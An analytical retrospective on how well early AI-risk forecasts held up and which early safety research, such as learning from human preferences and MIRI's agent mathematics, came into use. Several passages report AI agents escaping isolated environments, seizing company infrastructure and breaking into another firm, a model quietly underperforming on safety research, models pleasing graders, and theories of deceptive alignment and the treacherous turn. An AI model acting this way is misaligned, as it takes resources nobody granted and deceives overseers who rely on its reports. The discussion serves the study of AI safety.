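In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that AI might come from a gradual accumulation of working algorithms, built by researchers with "no deep understanding of how the combined system works". This describes today's models well. Engineers write the training procedure, but they don't write the rules the trained model follows, and nobody can fully explain how it produces its answers. The researchers in Yudkowsky's scenario also wrongly believed that their AI would be friendly. That fits less well, because some of today's developers openly say their technology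 might cause a catastrophe.

He was wrong about which algorithms would work. Backpropagation trains a neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. He compared early researchers' faith in networks trained this way to alchemy, because they had no good reason to expect intelligence from them. He may have been right about their reasons, but developers now train all the leading models by backpropagation, which few readers of his chapter would have expected.

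Yudkowsky also doubted that large computers would be the key to AI. According to Burden et al., the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, every 5.7 months until around 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. He expected better hardware to let people build AI with less understanding, which is close to what happened. But he thought only missing knowledge separated the world from dangerous AI, whereas nuclear weapons require large, visible installations. Yet the leading models of 2026 require enormous data centres. He also didn't expect people working on safe AI to need supercomputers, so a funder who followed his reasoning would not have tried to secure computing power for them.

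In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro made the more specific prediction that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would converge on the same architecture. It would have an explicit utility function, a formula that assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up resources only to return to where it started. He expected a system able to improve itself to find and remove such weaknesses.

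Today's leading models have no explicit utility function of this kind. They may behave more consistently as they improve, but developers have built very capable systems without the design Omohundro considered nearly inevitable. Burden et al. note that humans don't obviously maximise a utility function either, so human-level intelligence doesn't require doing so.

Hubinger and colleagues came much closer. They considered a training process that searches for any program that scores well, and asked what goals the resulting program might have. But they had an easier task than Yudkowsky or Omohundro, because they were writing in 2019, about seven years into the deep learning boom.

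### How the systems would behave

Predictions about behaviour depended less on the AI's design. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers prevented this. The short version in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) is that a machine aiming to play good chess can't play if it is off, so it should try to stay on. In the 2008 talk, he said that a carelessly designed chess robot would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

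According to Muehlhauser, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents disobeyed their instructions in 2026 by breaking out of their isolated environments, taking over parts of the company's infrastructure, getting access to the internet and breaking into another company, Hugging Face. This is good evidence that AI agents can take resources that nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence that they protect themselves, because an agent may break into a computer to complete a task without doing anything to avoid being switched off.

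The wording of Omohundro's claim makes it hard to refute. If a system shows no sign of protecting itself, he can answer that it isn't advanced enough or that its designers prevented the behaviour. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades without resisting being switched off, but they may not count as sufficiently advanced.

Another of his predictions looks too broad. He expected almost all systems to protect their measures of success from corruption, because a system whose goal is to win at chess gains nothing from a false record of its wins. He recognised that a robot told to maximise the number in its win counter would be an exception, because it can increase the number without playing.

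Systems trained by reward (reinforcement learning) may often be closer to the exception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that this training can teach models to please their grader. When the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, versions from later in training sided more with the grader. The result comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in released models.

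The same study bears on an argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and treat that happiness as their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could behave well while it was weak and later fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would never mistake those for happy people.

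So far, Hibbard seems to have been right about recognition, because today's models usually understand what people mean. Yudkowsky was right that understanding might not be enough. The models in the grader study had learned what their users or developers wanted, but the later versions still tended to favour the grader.

Bostrom expected bad behaviour to come without warning. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, he imagined that driverless vehicles and military robots would cause accidents at first and then become safer as they became smarter. People would conclude that smarter AI is safer. A more general system would then do as well as possible in every test until it was strong enough to defeat its developers, when it would turn on them. Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*.

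Later events have matched Bostrom's story only in part. OpenAI's agents broke their instructions before AI was strong enough to defeat its developers, so people have had warnings that the researchers in the story never got. Bostrom imagined a few "doomsayers" opposing a confident industry, but in 2026 some of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies. He was right that development would continue through accidents and public debate. He also suggested that a system might malfunction in ways that mislead the engineers studying it, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

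No treacherous turn has happened, but this is weak evidence against the theory, which predicts good behaviour until the turn. Misbehaviour by weaker systems is better evidence against it, at least as a description of how AI systems generally behave. A more capable system might still hide its intentions better.

Hubinger and colleagues explained how ordinary training could produce such a system. A trained model might pursue a goal that differs from what the training rewarded. If it understood that it was being trained and expected its developers to correct misbehaviour, it would have a reason to behave well until training ended. The researchers called this *deceptive alignment*.

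The grader study supports Hubinger and colleagues' general claim that training can produce an aim developers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence of deceptive alignment, because a model might be pleasing the grader as an end in itself rather than to avoid being changed. Hubinger and colleagues also defined an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective represented inside it. Researchers haven't settled whether today's large models fit that definition.

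### How fast it would happen

In 2006 Yudkowsky thought AI would most likely make sharp jumps in intelligence. He described one way a very fast AI might build its own molecular machinery about a week after solving a problem in biology. Nothing like this has happened. He also warned that people couldn't count on noticing AI long before it arrived, but the public has been using increasingly capable language models for several years.

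Bostrom was more cautious about speed. As Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 6*, he described the growth of a machine's intelligence as

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty.

He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract investment and the AI would begin to improve itself. He thought the difficulty would probably fall. He concluded that AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it within minutes to years, though he couldn't exclude a transition lasting decades.

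That forecast is hard to score because people disagree about whether AI has reached human level. *Book Review* (Eden, 2026) quotes several narrower claims from Bostrom's book. The table also includes one about reading the internet, which Grace describes.

| Bostrom's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Go programs were improving by about one rank a year in 2012 and might beat the world champion in about a decade | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had mastered the game by the end of 2016 |
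| An AI that understood language as well as an adult could already do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be a very short step from it | Models became fluent years before they could do many other kinds of work well |
| Demand for computers to run digital minds might push up the cost of hardware | Demand from AI companies did push it up |
| A human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading the whole internet | Developers trained models on much of the internet long before they approached human level |

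Eden calls the Go forecast "spot on", which is generous, since AlphaGo took less than half the time forecast. He considers the language forecast far off, because in April 2026 he saw neither general intelligence nor faster progress in science. His point about science is now out of date, since Live Science reported in September that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Even so, that result came several years after the first fluent models, which is longer than "a very short step" suggests.

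The claim about the internet matters most because it was one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to improve suddenly. Another was that a project could buy much more hardware once its AI reached human level. A commenter on Grace's summary objected in 2014 that developers would already have used both resources before their AI reached that level, and this is largely what happened. The weakness in Bostrom's argument was therefore visible at the time.

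Bostrom also wrote that machine intelligence was likely to "swoosh right by" the human level. A participant in the *Superintelligence reading group* complained that he gave little reason for the claim in that passage. In practice, AI has passed people at different times in different subjects. It beat the best Go players about ten years before it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in late 2026 skilled staff were still better at some everyday research tasks.

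The early writers were less specific about dates. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes Bostrom's view that human-level AI had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. An exchange published by Econlib (2016) includes a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years, apparently Yudkowsky's, which runs from 2024 to 2056. Little that could have happened by 2026 would contradict either forecast. Both were still useful because they gave people a reason to take an early date seriously.

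### How the sceptics did

In 2019, Robin Hanson forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks badly wrong, though it could still come true. Steady progress over a century would have covered only about 7% of the distance by 2026, but in those seven years language models went from writing a few plausible paragraphs to doing a good deal of the leading AI companies' own research.

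Hanson did much better on how progress would happen. In a 2014 post that Brundage quotes, he wrote that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". He saw no plausible way, then, for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. In 2026, several companies have models of similar ability, and the best freely available ones are only some months behind. Progress has been gradual, as Hanson expected, but much faster than he expected.

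Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite mistake. He took an early arrival seriously but expected it to be more sudden than it has been. A funder who trusted Hanson about the date would have kept the field very small just before the world needed it. Trusting Yudkowsky about suddenness might have led a funder to neglect work that depends on gradual progress, such as testing each generation of models and learning from its failures.

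Hanson was also wrong about the technology. He attributed most of the risk from AI to computer emulations of human brains, which nobody has yet built. One of the essays he wrote for his debate collection with Yudkowsky and colleagues is called *Emulations Go Foom*.

Other sceptics' predictions had mixed results. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio, who later called for much more spending on safety, suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity, leaving computers as smart as people but with quick access to far more knowledge. He called such ideas informed guesses. No such wall had stopped progress by late 2026, though the language models of a few years ago fit his description of these computers fairly well.

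A writer for the research group Responsible Intelligent Systems argued in *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) that Omohundro's chess robot made no sense. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its programmers defined, so looking for ways to win outside the game was "impossible by definition". This is a good argument about ordinary chess programs, but it fails for agents that write and run code, because their possible actions include interfering with the computers around them. Like Omohundro, the writer relied on an assumption about how people would build AI.

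According to the subtitle of Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), a lot has to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for catastrophe to follow. Nobody can yet test this claim or the early writers' central warning that AI could end in catastrophe.

In 2015, one journalist complained that fear of AI was distracting effective altruists from helping poor people and animals. He now says he was obviously wrong to take the technology so lightly. He had assumed that if AI was such a big deal, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. Their inaction was a poor guide, because most computer scientists hadn't foreseen how far deep learning would go either. His mistake doesn't show that the people he criticised were doing useful research.

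### From a correct warning to useful research

A convincing warning can raise the probability a funder assigns to a danger from 1% to 10%, which makes one more researcher on it ten times as valuable. But if nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like, the work might be only a tenth as tractable as it would be with a working example, which would cancel out the gain.

Omohundro expected engineers to respond to his warning by working out how to design safe systems. Instead, some people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to argue with him. Even if they had all agreed, engineers would have had nothing to test a safeguard on in 2008, because no AI system was capable enough to show most of the behaviour he described. They could have studied machines with explicit utility functions, but developers went on to build a different kind of system.

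Yudkowsky proposed that researchers start on the mathematics of friendly AI years in advance, because firm foundations would take a long time. He raised the possibility of an AI that could prove its goals would stay the same when it rewrote its own code. If that work only applies to systems whose goals are written out in code, it is of little use for a neural network whose goals nobody can read.

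Brundage found the same gap in Bostrom's book. He thought Bostrom made a persuasive case for taking the risk seriously, but that none of the book's better solutions was detailed enough to use soon. For example, Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but said little about which technologies he meant or how to do this.

Some of the early advice didn't depend on knowing how AI would be designed. Bostrom discussed the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the American stock market. A preprogrammed rule suspended trading when prices moved too far. Its designers had expected events too fast for human supervisors. Bostrom concluded that some safety measures must already be in place and work automatically. Engineers could apply this to almost any kind of AI by limiting which computers an agent can reach and cutting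 off its access if it tries to go further.

Researchers could also look for small versions of a predicted failure in the systems they already had, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed for several kinds of accident. Experiments on simple systems may be irrelevant to later ones, but they at least give researchers something to measure and a way to test proposed fixes.

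## Which early technical research came into use

Research can come into wide use without making a catastrophe less likely. Other people might have invented the same thing at the same time, or the research might mainly have made AI easier to sell. It therefore helps to ask whether developers use each early line of work in 2026, whether it would have appeared at about the same time anyway, and whether it reduced risk. Anyone can check what developers use, but we can only guess what would have happened without the work.

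### The five problems of 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident. They wanted problems that researchers could already experiment on, and thought that talk of superintelligent machines often led to imprecise speculation. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office.

A robot might knock over a vase that stands on its shortest route. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they can't list everything it shouldn't break. If they penalise every change to the room, the robot may try to stop people from moving things. They could penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. Researchers kept working on such penalties, for example in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex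 Environments* (2020), but the penalties seem to play little part in training the leading models of 2026. Those models have learned from text that people dislike broken vases, and developers rely mostly on instructions, feedback and limits on what an agent can reach. These measures didn't stop OpenAI's agents from taking over parts of the company's infrastructure.

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex, and it is still a serious problem in 2026. The models that learned to please their grader are a recent example. One defence Amodei and colleagues proposed was a "trip wire", a weakness left in deliberately so that people are alerted if a system exploits it. Evaluators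 now give models tempting chances to misbehave for much the same reason. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a capable system might recognise the trip wire, and Anthropic now has a similar worry about models that recognise tests.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training a system when judging its work properly takes too long to do every time. A person could spend hours inspecting an office that a robot has cleaned, but not after every attempt. One suggestion was to train a model to predict the person's verdict and use its predictions the rest of the time. Chatbot developers now do this routinely. Nobody has an equally good method for work that people can't judge even with hours to spend.

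The robot also has to learn without trying anything disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Developers mostly let models practise in isolated computer environments, where mistakes do no harm unless the isolation fails. It failed during Claude's security tests, when a configuration mistake connected Claude to the real internet.

Finally, an AI system may learn habits that are safe in an office but dangerous in a factory. Training on much of the internet has made models far better at handling unfamiliar situations, but developers still can't be sure that a model that behaves well in tests will do so elsewhere.

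*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into tests in simple simulated worlds. Two standard learning algorithms became quite good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted, because neither had a mechanism for detecting the difference. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 list, regrouped the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. The problems are still open. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI safety incidents now affect millions of users.

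Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and unfamiliar situations, but much less about side effects and reward hacking. Developers would have noticed reward hacking anyway once their own systems started doing it. Their list of problems probably gave researchers a few years' head start on it and a respectable way to study it without believing in superintelligence, but nobody has measured how much difference the head start made.

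### Teaching a machine what people prefer

A year later, two members of the same group helped show that a machine could learn its goal from people's choices. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. A person could score everything the robot does, but that might take thousands of hours because the robot needs so much practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second neural network, now usually called a reward model, to predict people's preferences and supply the reward in their place.

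A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for two clips are *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*).

The predicted chance that people will choose a clip with a total score of 2 over one with a total of 1 is therefore about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the system practises behaviour that earns a high predicted score, which produces new clips for people to compare.

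Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the system. With 700 human comparisons, the system did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as systems that could see the score. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The system did better than ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. At the American minimum wage, about 5,000 comparisons cost $36, not much more than the $25 of computing to train on an Atari game.

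In further tests, a program replaced the human judges and picked whichever clip had the higher real score. The results were worse when the program gave all its feedback at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally could go on forever. The reward model gave this behaviour a high reward, though a person would not have approved of it. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

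Christiano tried the method on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. A bigger team at OpenAI finished its first project of this kind in 2019. InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions, came next, followed by ChatGPT in 2022. *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on the website LessWrong by Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, traces the method forward to DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and Anthropic's early assistants.

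Developers still use reward models in 2026, but human choices are only one source of reward. AI models now provide much of the feedback, and some rewards come from programs that check answers, for example by running tests on code.

### Whether others would have done it

The idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, which had dealt only with much simpler tasks. At Berkeley, a student of the roboticist Anca Dragan was doing what Dragan calls "RLHF before it was cool" in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Christiano and colleagues' new result was that the method worked with large neural networks and needed about a thousand times less human feedback than scoring everything directly.

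That result may have taken longer without people who worried about AI risk. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the main projects outside OpenAI were at Anthropic and DeepMind, and people who had worked on safety at OpenAI had leading roles in both. Still, the method is useful to anyone selling a chatbot, and Christiano thinks somebody would have developed it eventually. One commenter expects that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed it for ChatGPT. But Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and without early safety research he might not have been interested in the subject either.

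A reasonable guess is that safety researchers brought the method forward by one to four years, which limits both the credit and the blame they can get. If chatbots would have used human feedback three years later anyway, the early work is responsible for three years of better-behaved models and extra sales, but not for everything that has happened since.

### Safer models or better products

In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on human feedback. He thought it was hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before trying the basic solution, since researchers learn more from building a system and watching it fail than from arguing about how it might fail. Most of the more ambitious proposals also need a reward learned from a judge that is expensive to consult. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought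 powerful AI forward by a few days.

One critic estimated far greater harm. He considered human feedback almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chat assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also objected that people credit the same boom to OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's money, Google's caution and much else, and that these shares add up to far more than the whole boom.

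Ngo sides with the critic. He notes that OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Beth Barnes of METR told him that this comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the small model had been trained on the labellers' own preferences. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on Sparrow: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

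The evidence suggests that human feedback helped sell AI more than Christiano acknowledged, though $10 billion is only a guess. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe is harder to assess. It makes models more helpful and less likely to do things that look bad. But it rewards whatever the grader approves of, including mistakes the grader can't see, and a model that learns to please its grader could be dangerous if it became much more capable than the grader. Christiano knew this in 2017 and intended human feedback as a first step.

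### The next step that mostly didn't come

By about 2018, researchers had proposed three ways to supervise AI on work too difficult for a person to judge alone. In Christiano's *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for several copies of an AI to answer. Developers then train a new AI to match the whole team, and repeat the process with copies of the new one. In Geoffrey Irving's *debate*, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which one has won. In Jan Leike's *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help people judge the work of the next AI.

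Yudkowsky objected that amplification hides the difficulty in how the copies interact, since a team of harmless assistants could still produce a harmful plan. Ngo agrees and considers debate the only one of the three with substantial theoretical results. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of this kind, and neither went very far.

Something like recursive reward modelling did come into use. Anthropic replaced some of its human feedback with AI feedback, then used models to write tests and search for one another's faults. But a company would do this anyway to save money, and it achieves the original aim only if people can tell whether the AI judges are right. Ngo doubts that Anthropic can reliably track whether even its current models are deceiving it. The proposals may still prove useful, because the problem they address is more urgent now than in 2018.

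### MIRI's mathematics of agents

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. It hoped that people who understood this could design advanced AI without making mistakes that nobody had thought to look for. One topic was logical uncertainty. Under standard probability theory, a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including every digit of pi. A real system that hasn't calculated a distant digit should presumably give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance, and MIRI looked for a general rule for such cases. It also studied how a system could trust the reasoning of a more powerful successor that it couldn't simulate.

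In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed five of MIRI's best recent results with the help of four technical advisers and eight outside academics. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years, which ten years later looks like the relevant scenario.

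Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made a grant at all partly because it was unsure of its own judgement, and partly because MIRI had explained the alignment problem in detail when few others were thinking about it. Open Philanthropy also valued having some people in the field who expected standard approaches to go wrong.

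All four of the review's advisers, Christiano, Olah, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took a very different approach from MIRI's. They may have favoured their own kind of research, though Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless the discussions were longer than they had time for.

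In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI if the research matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback would leave little for MIRI's work to add. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of the kind MIRI sought had helped anyone fix a real AI system.

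A 10% chance can easily justify a small programme. Under the calculation in which $10 billion of AI safety work must lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 to be worthwhile, a $20 million programme must lower it by only 1 in 33 million. That sum was about ten years of MIRI's budget at the time. A better objection is that the same money could have paid for research on neural networks. Dewey's 10% estimate was also conditional on MIRI's research maturing, and $20 million might not have been enough for that.

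In December 2020, MIRI's director Nate Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". This was a separate, engineering-heavy programme, and MIRI never published most of it. In January 2024, MIRI said the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It kept some research going but gave priority to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people.

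According to a 2023 defence of mathematical research, machine learning researchers often study problems that theorists identified years earlier, methods that work on human-level AI may fail on something far more capable, and the theory is unlikely to speed up AI. Another of its arguments was that advanced AI might take decades, which now looks less likely. Some people in the field claim less for this research, including one early contributor who describes it as extremely enjoyable mathematics without much connection to the AI that companies are building.

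The work may have helped indirectly. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote two of the papers in the 2016 review, also helped describe deceptive alignment in 2019. That idea applies to neural networks, and researchers still test for it. MIRI's unanswered questions could also become easier to settle now that AI can prove difficult theorems, if somebody has stated the questions precisely. The answers would help only if they apply to real systems. But no leading developer appears to use the mathematics itself. The work is a clear example of nearsightedness, because MIRI had to choose its subject before anyone knew what kind of AI would succeed.

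### The charge that safety research sped up AI

Ngo argues in his retrospective that people working on alignment did a great deal to make AI more capable, and that the term "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a result. He thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done very little differently in the papers that applied human feedback to language models. Another of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could browse the web. Some staff counted it as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and ChatGPT later reused much of its code.

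Ngo also criticises a common justification for such work, that faster progress now leaves less room for a sudden and more dangerous jump later. Christiano used this argument for work on human feedback. Ngo notes that people can use it to defend speeding up almost anything, as long as they assume something else will limit progress later.

Ngo saw much of this from the inside, and he describes in detail who built what. His account of people's motives is less certain, since he often infers that they were rationalising. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who said they wanted to advance safety ahead of capabilities did nearly the opposite, and he doesn't think anyone should trust such people with power.

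One reader suggests a simpler explanation, that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe. In that case, honest and careful people might have ended up with a similar record. Another asks what the balance would have been if nobody had worked on alignment. Ngo doesn't estimate this, though he rejects the claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. He now works on the mathematics of agents, and acknowledges that readers could suspect him of promoting his own field.

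His verdict is fairly convincing for human feedback and the related work on language models. It fits the rest of the early research badly, because penalties for side effects, tests in toy worlds and theorems about ideal agents probably did very little to speed up AI. Safety researchers' effect on the founding of AI companies is a separate question.

The same problem could recur. Ngo expects several current strategies to repeat old mistakes, and his list, quoted in a response titled *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, includes building automated alignment researchers. An agent that can run safety experiments can usually run other AI experiments too.

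### Whether a few successes pay for the rest

| Line of research | In use in 2026? | Would it have appeared anyway? | Did it reduce the risk of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Yes, in training chatbots | Yes, probably one to four years later | Unclear, because it improved behaviour and also sales |
| The five problems of 2016 | Partly: reward hacking and oversight are active subjects, but penalties for side effects are little used | Mostly, once AI systems began to show the faults | Probably a little |
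| Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling | Partly: AI models judge other models' work | AI judges yes, the theory of debate perhaps not | Little so far |
| MIRI's mathematics of agents | No | Probably not | Little directly, perhaps some through its people and ideas |

The most widely used of the four lines of research is also the one that companies had the strongest reason to develop on their own. MIRI's mathematics is the least likely to have been developed anyway, and nobody uses it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a safety method that improves a product will attract commercial researchers. A funder's early support for such a method therefore changes less than its later popularity suggests.

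A success rate from this table would mean little. Counting the five problems of 2016 separately would turn four lines into eight and change the share in use. MIRI's unpublished programme isn't in the table because outsiders can't judge it, though its own director considered it a failure. Adding early interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, would probably make the record look better. Even Ngo praises the interpretability work of Chris Olah's team.

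One large success can make up for many failures. Suppose each of the four lines of research used one unit of resources and three of them achieved nothing. If human feedback was worth 20 units, it returned five times what all four lines used. But it might have done 20 units of harm by bringing dangerous AI closer before anyone could control it. If there is a 60% chance that it helped and a 40% chance that it did harm, its expected value is 4 units, and the four lines together break even. If the chances are 50% each, its expected value is zero, and the four lines together have an expected loss of 4 units.

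One great success usually makes a start-up portfolio worthwhile, because an investor can't lose more than the price of the shares. Safety research, however, can do harm that far exceeds its cost. The value of the early technical work therefore depends less on how many lines of research came into use than on whether training with human feedback made the world safer, and people who helped develop that method still disagree about whether it did.

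## How early work affected the growth of the field and the race to build AI

Early researchers also recruited people, persuaded donors and helped start companies, and this work may have mattered more than their technical results. Its effect is harder to judge, because the same few donors and arguments helped create both today's safety teams and some of the AI companies those teams worry about.

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, began by trying to make advanced AI arrive sooner. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000 and founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins that July. MIRI now describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The founders assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave this up within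 about three years, and the institute turned to the alignment problem. Until 2006, it still stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI.

### How the money and people arrived

*Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, as the main early donors. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and well-known people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking began to talk about the danger of AI. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, compared with the $1.65 million that MIRI spent that year.

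The next large donor was Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk one of its focus areas in 2016.

| Year | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy to MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy to start CSET | $55 million over five years |
| 2021 | Tallinn to various groups, many working on AI safety | $15–20 million |

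MIRI can claim some credit for this money. Open Philanthropy wrote that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to fund work on it. Open Philanthropy's four grants in the table total about $89 million. If MIRI was responsible for even a tenth of that, it brought in about $9 million, more than four times its annual budget at the time.

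MIRI may also have discouraged people from working on alignment. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid that colleagues would associate them with MIRI. Nobody knows how many researchers the field lost this way, but they could have been especially useful because they already knew how to train neural networks.

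Some early AI safety researchers later took senior jobs in companies and government. Paul Christiano worked with MIRI before he led research on human feedback at OpenAI. He founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American government's new AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, became chief scientist of its British counterpart. Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent systems before moving to Anthropic. When governments and companies suddenly wanted experts after 2022, these people already had years of experience that most students recruited in 2023 would still lack.

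### What the money produced

No study seems to compare people who received early safety grants with similar people who didn't. The 2015 grants might make one possible. About 300 teams applied and 37 won, so a researcher could check how many members of the teams that narrowly won, and of those that narrowly lost, were working on AI safety five or ten years later. If the losers had entered the field almost as often as the winners, the grants would have paid mostly for work people would have done anyway.

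The field grew from at most 30 people in 2015 to about 1,100 in 2025, or about 43% a year, though the later count includes more kinds of work. If the same growth would have started two years later without early recruiting, then by a rough calculation the recruiters added about 1,500 researcher-years by 2025. If they spent 50 years of working time on recruiting, each hour produced about 30 hours of later work, or about 18 if they brought the growth forward by only one year.

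In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) thought that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. With a two-year head start, the calculation reaches that figure only if the recruiters spent just 15 years of working time. Ord's figure was therefore probably somewhat high, but recruiting still looks very worthwhile if the recruits did useful work and didn't make the danger arrive sooner.

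### How the early advocates helped the companies

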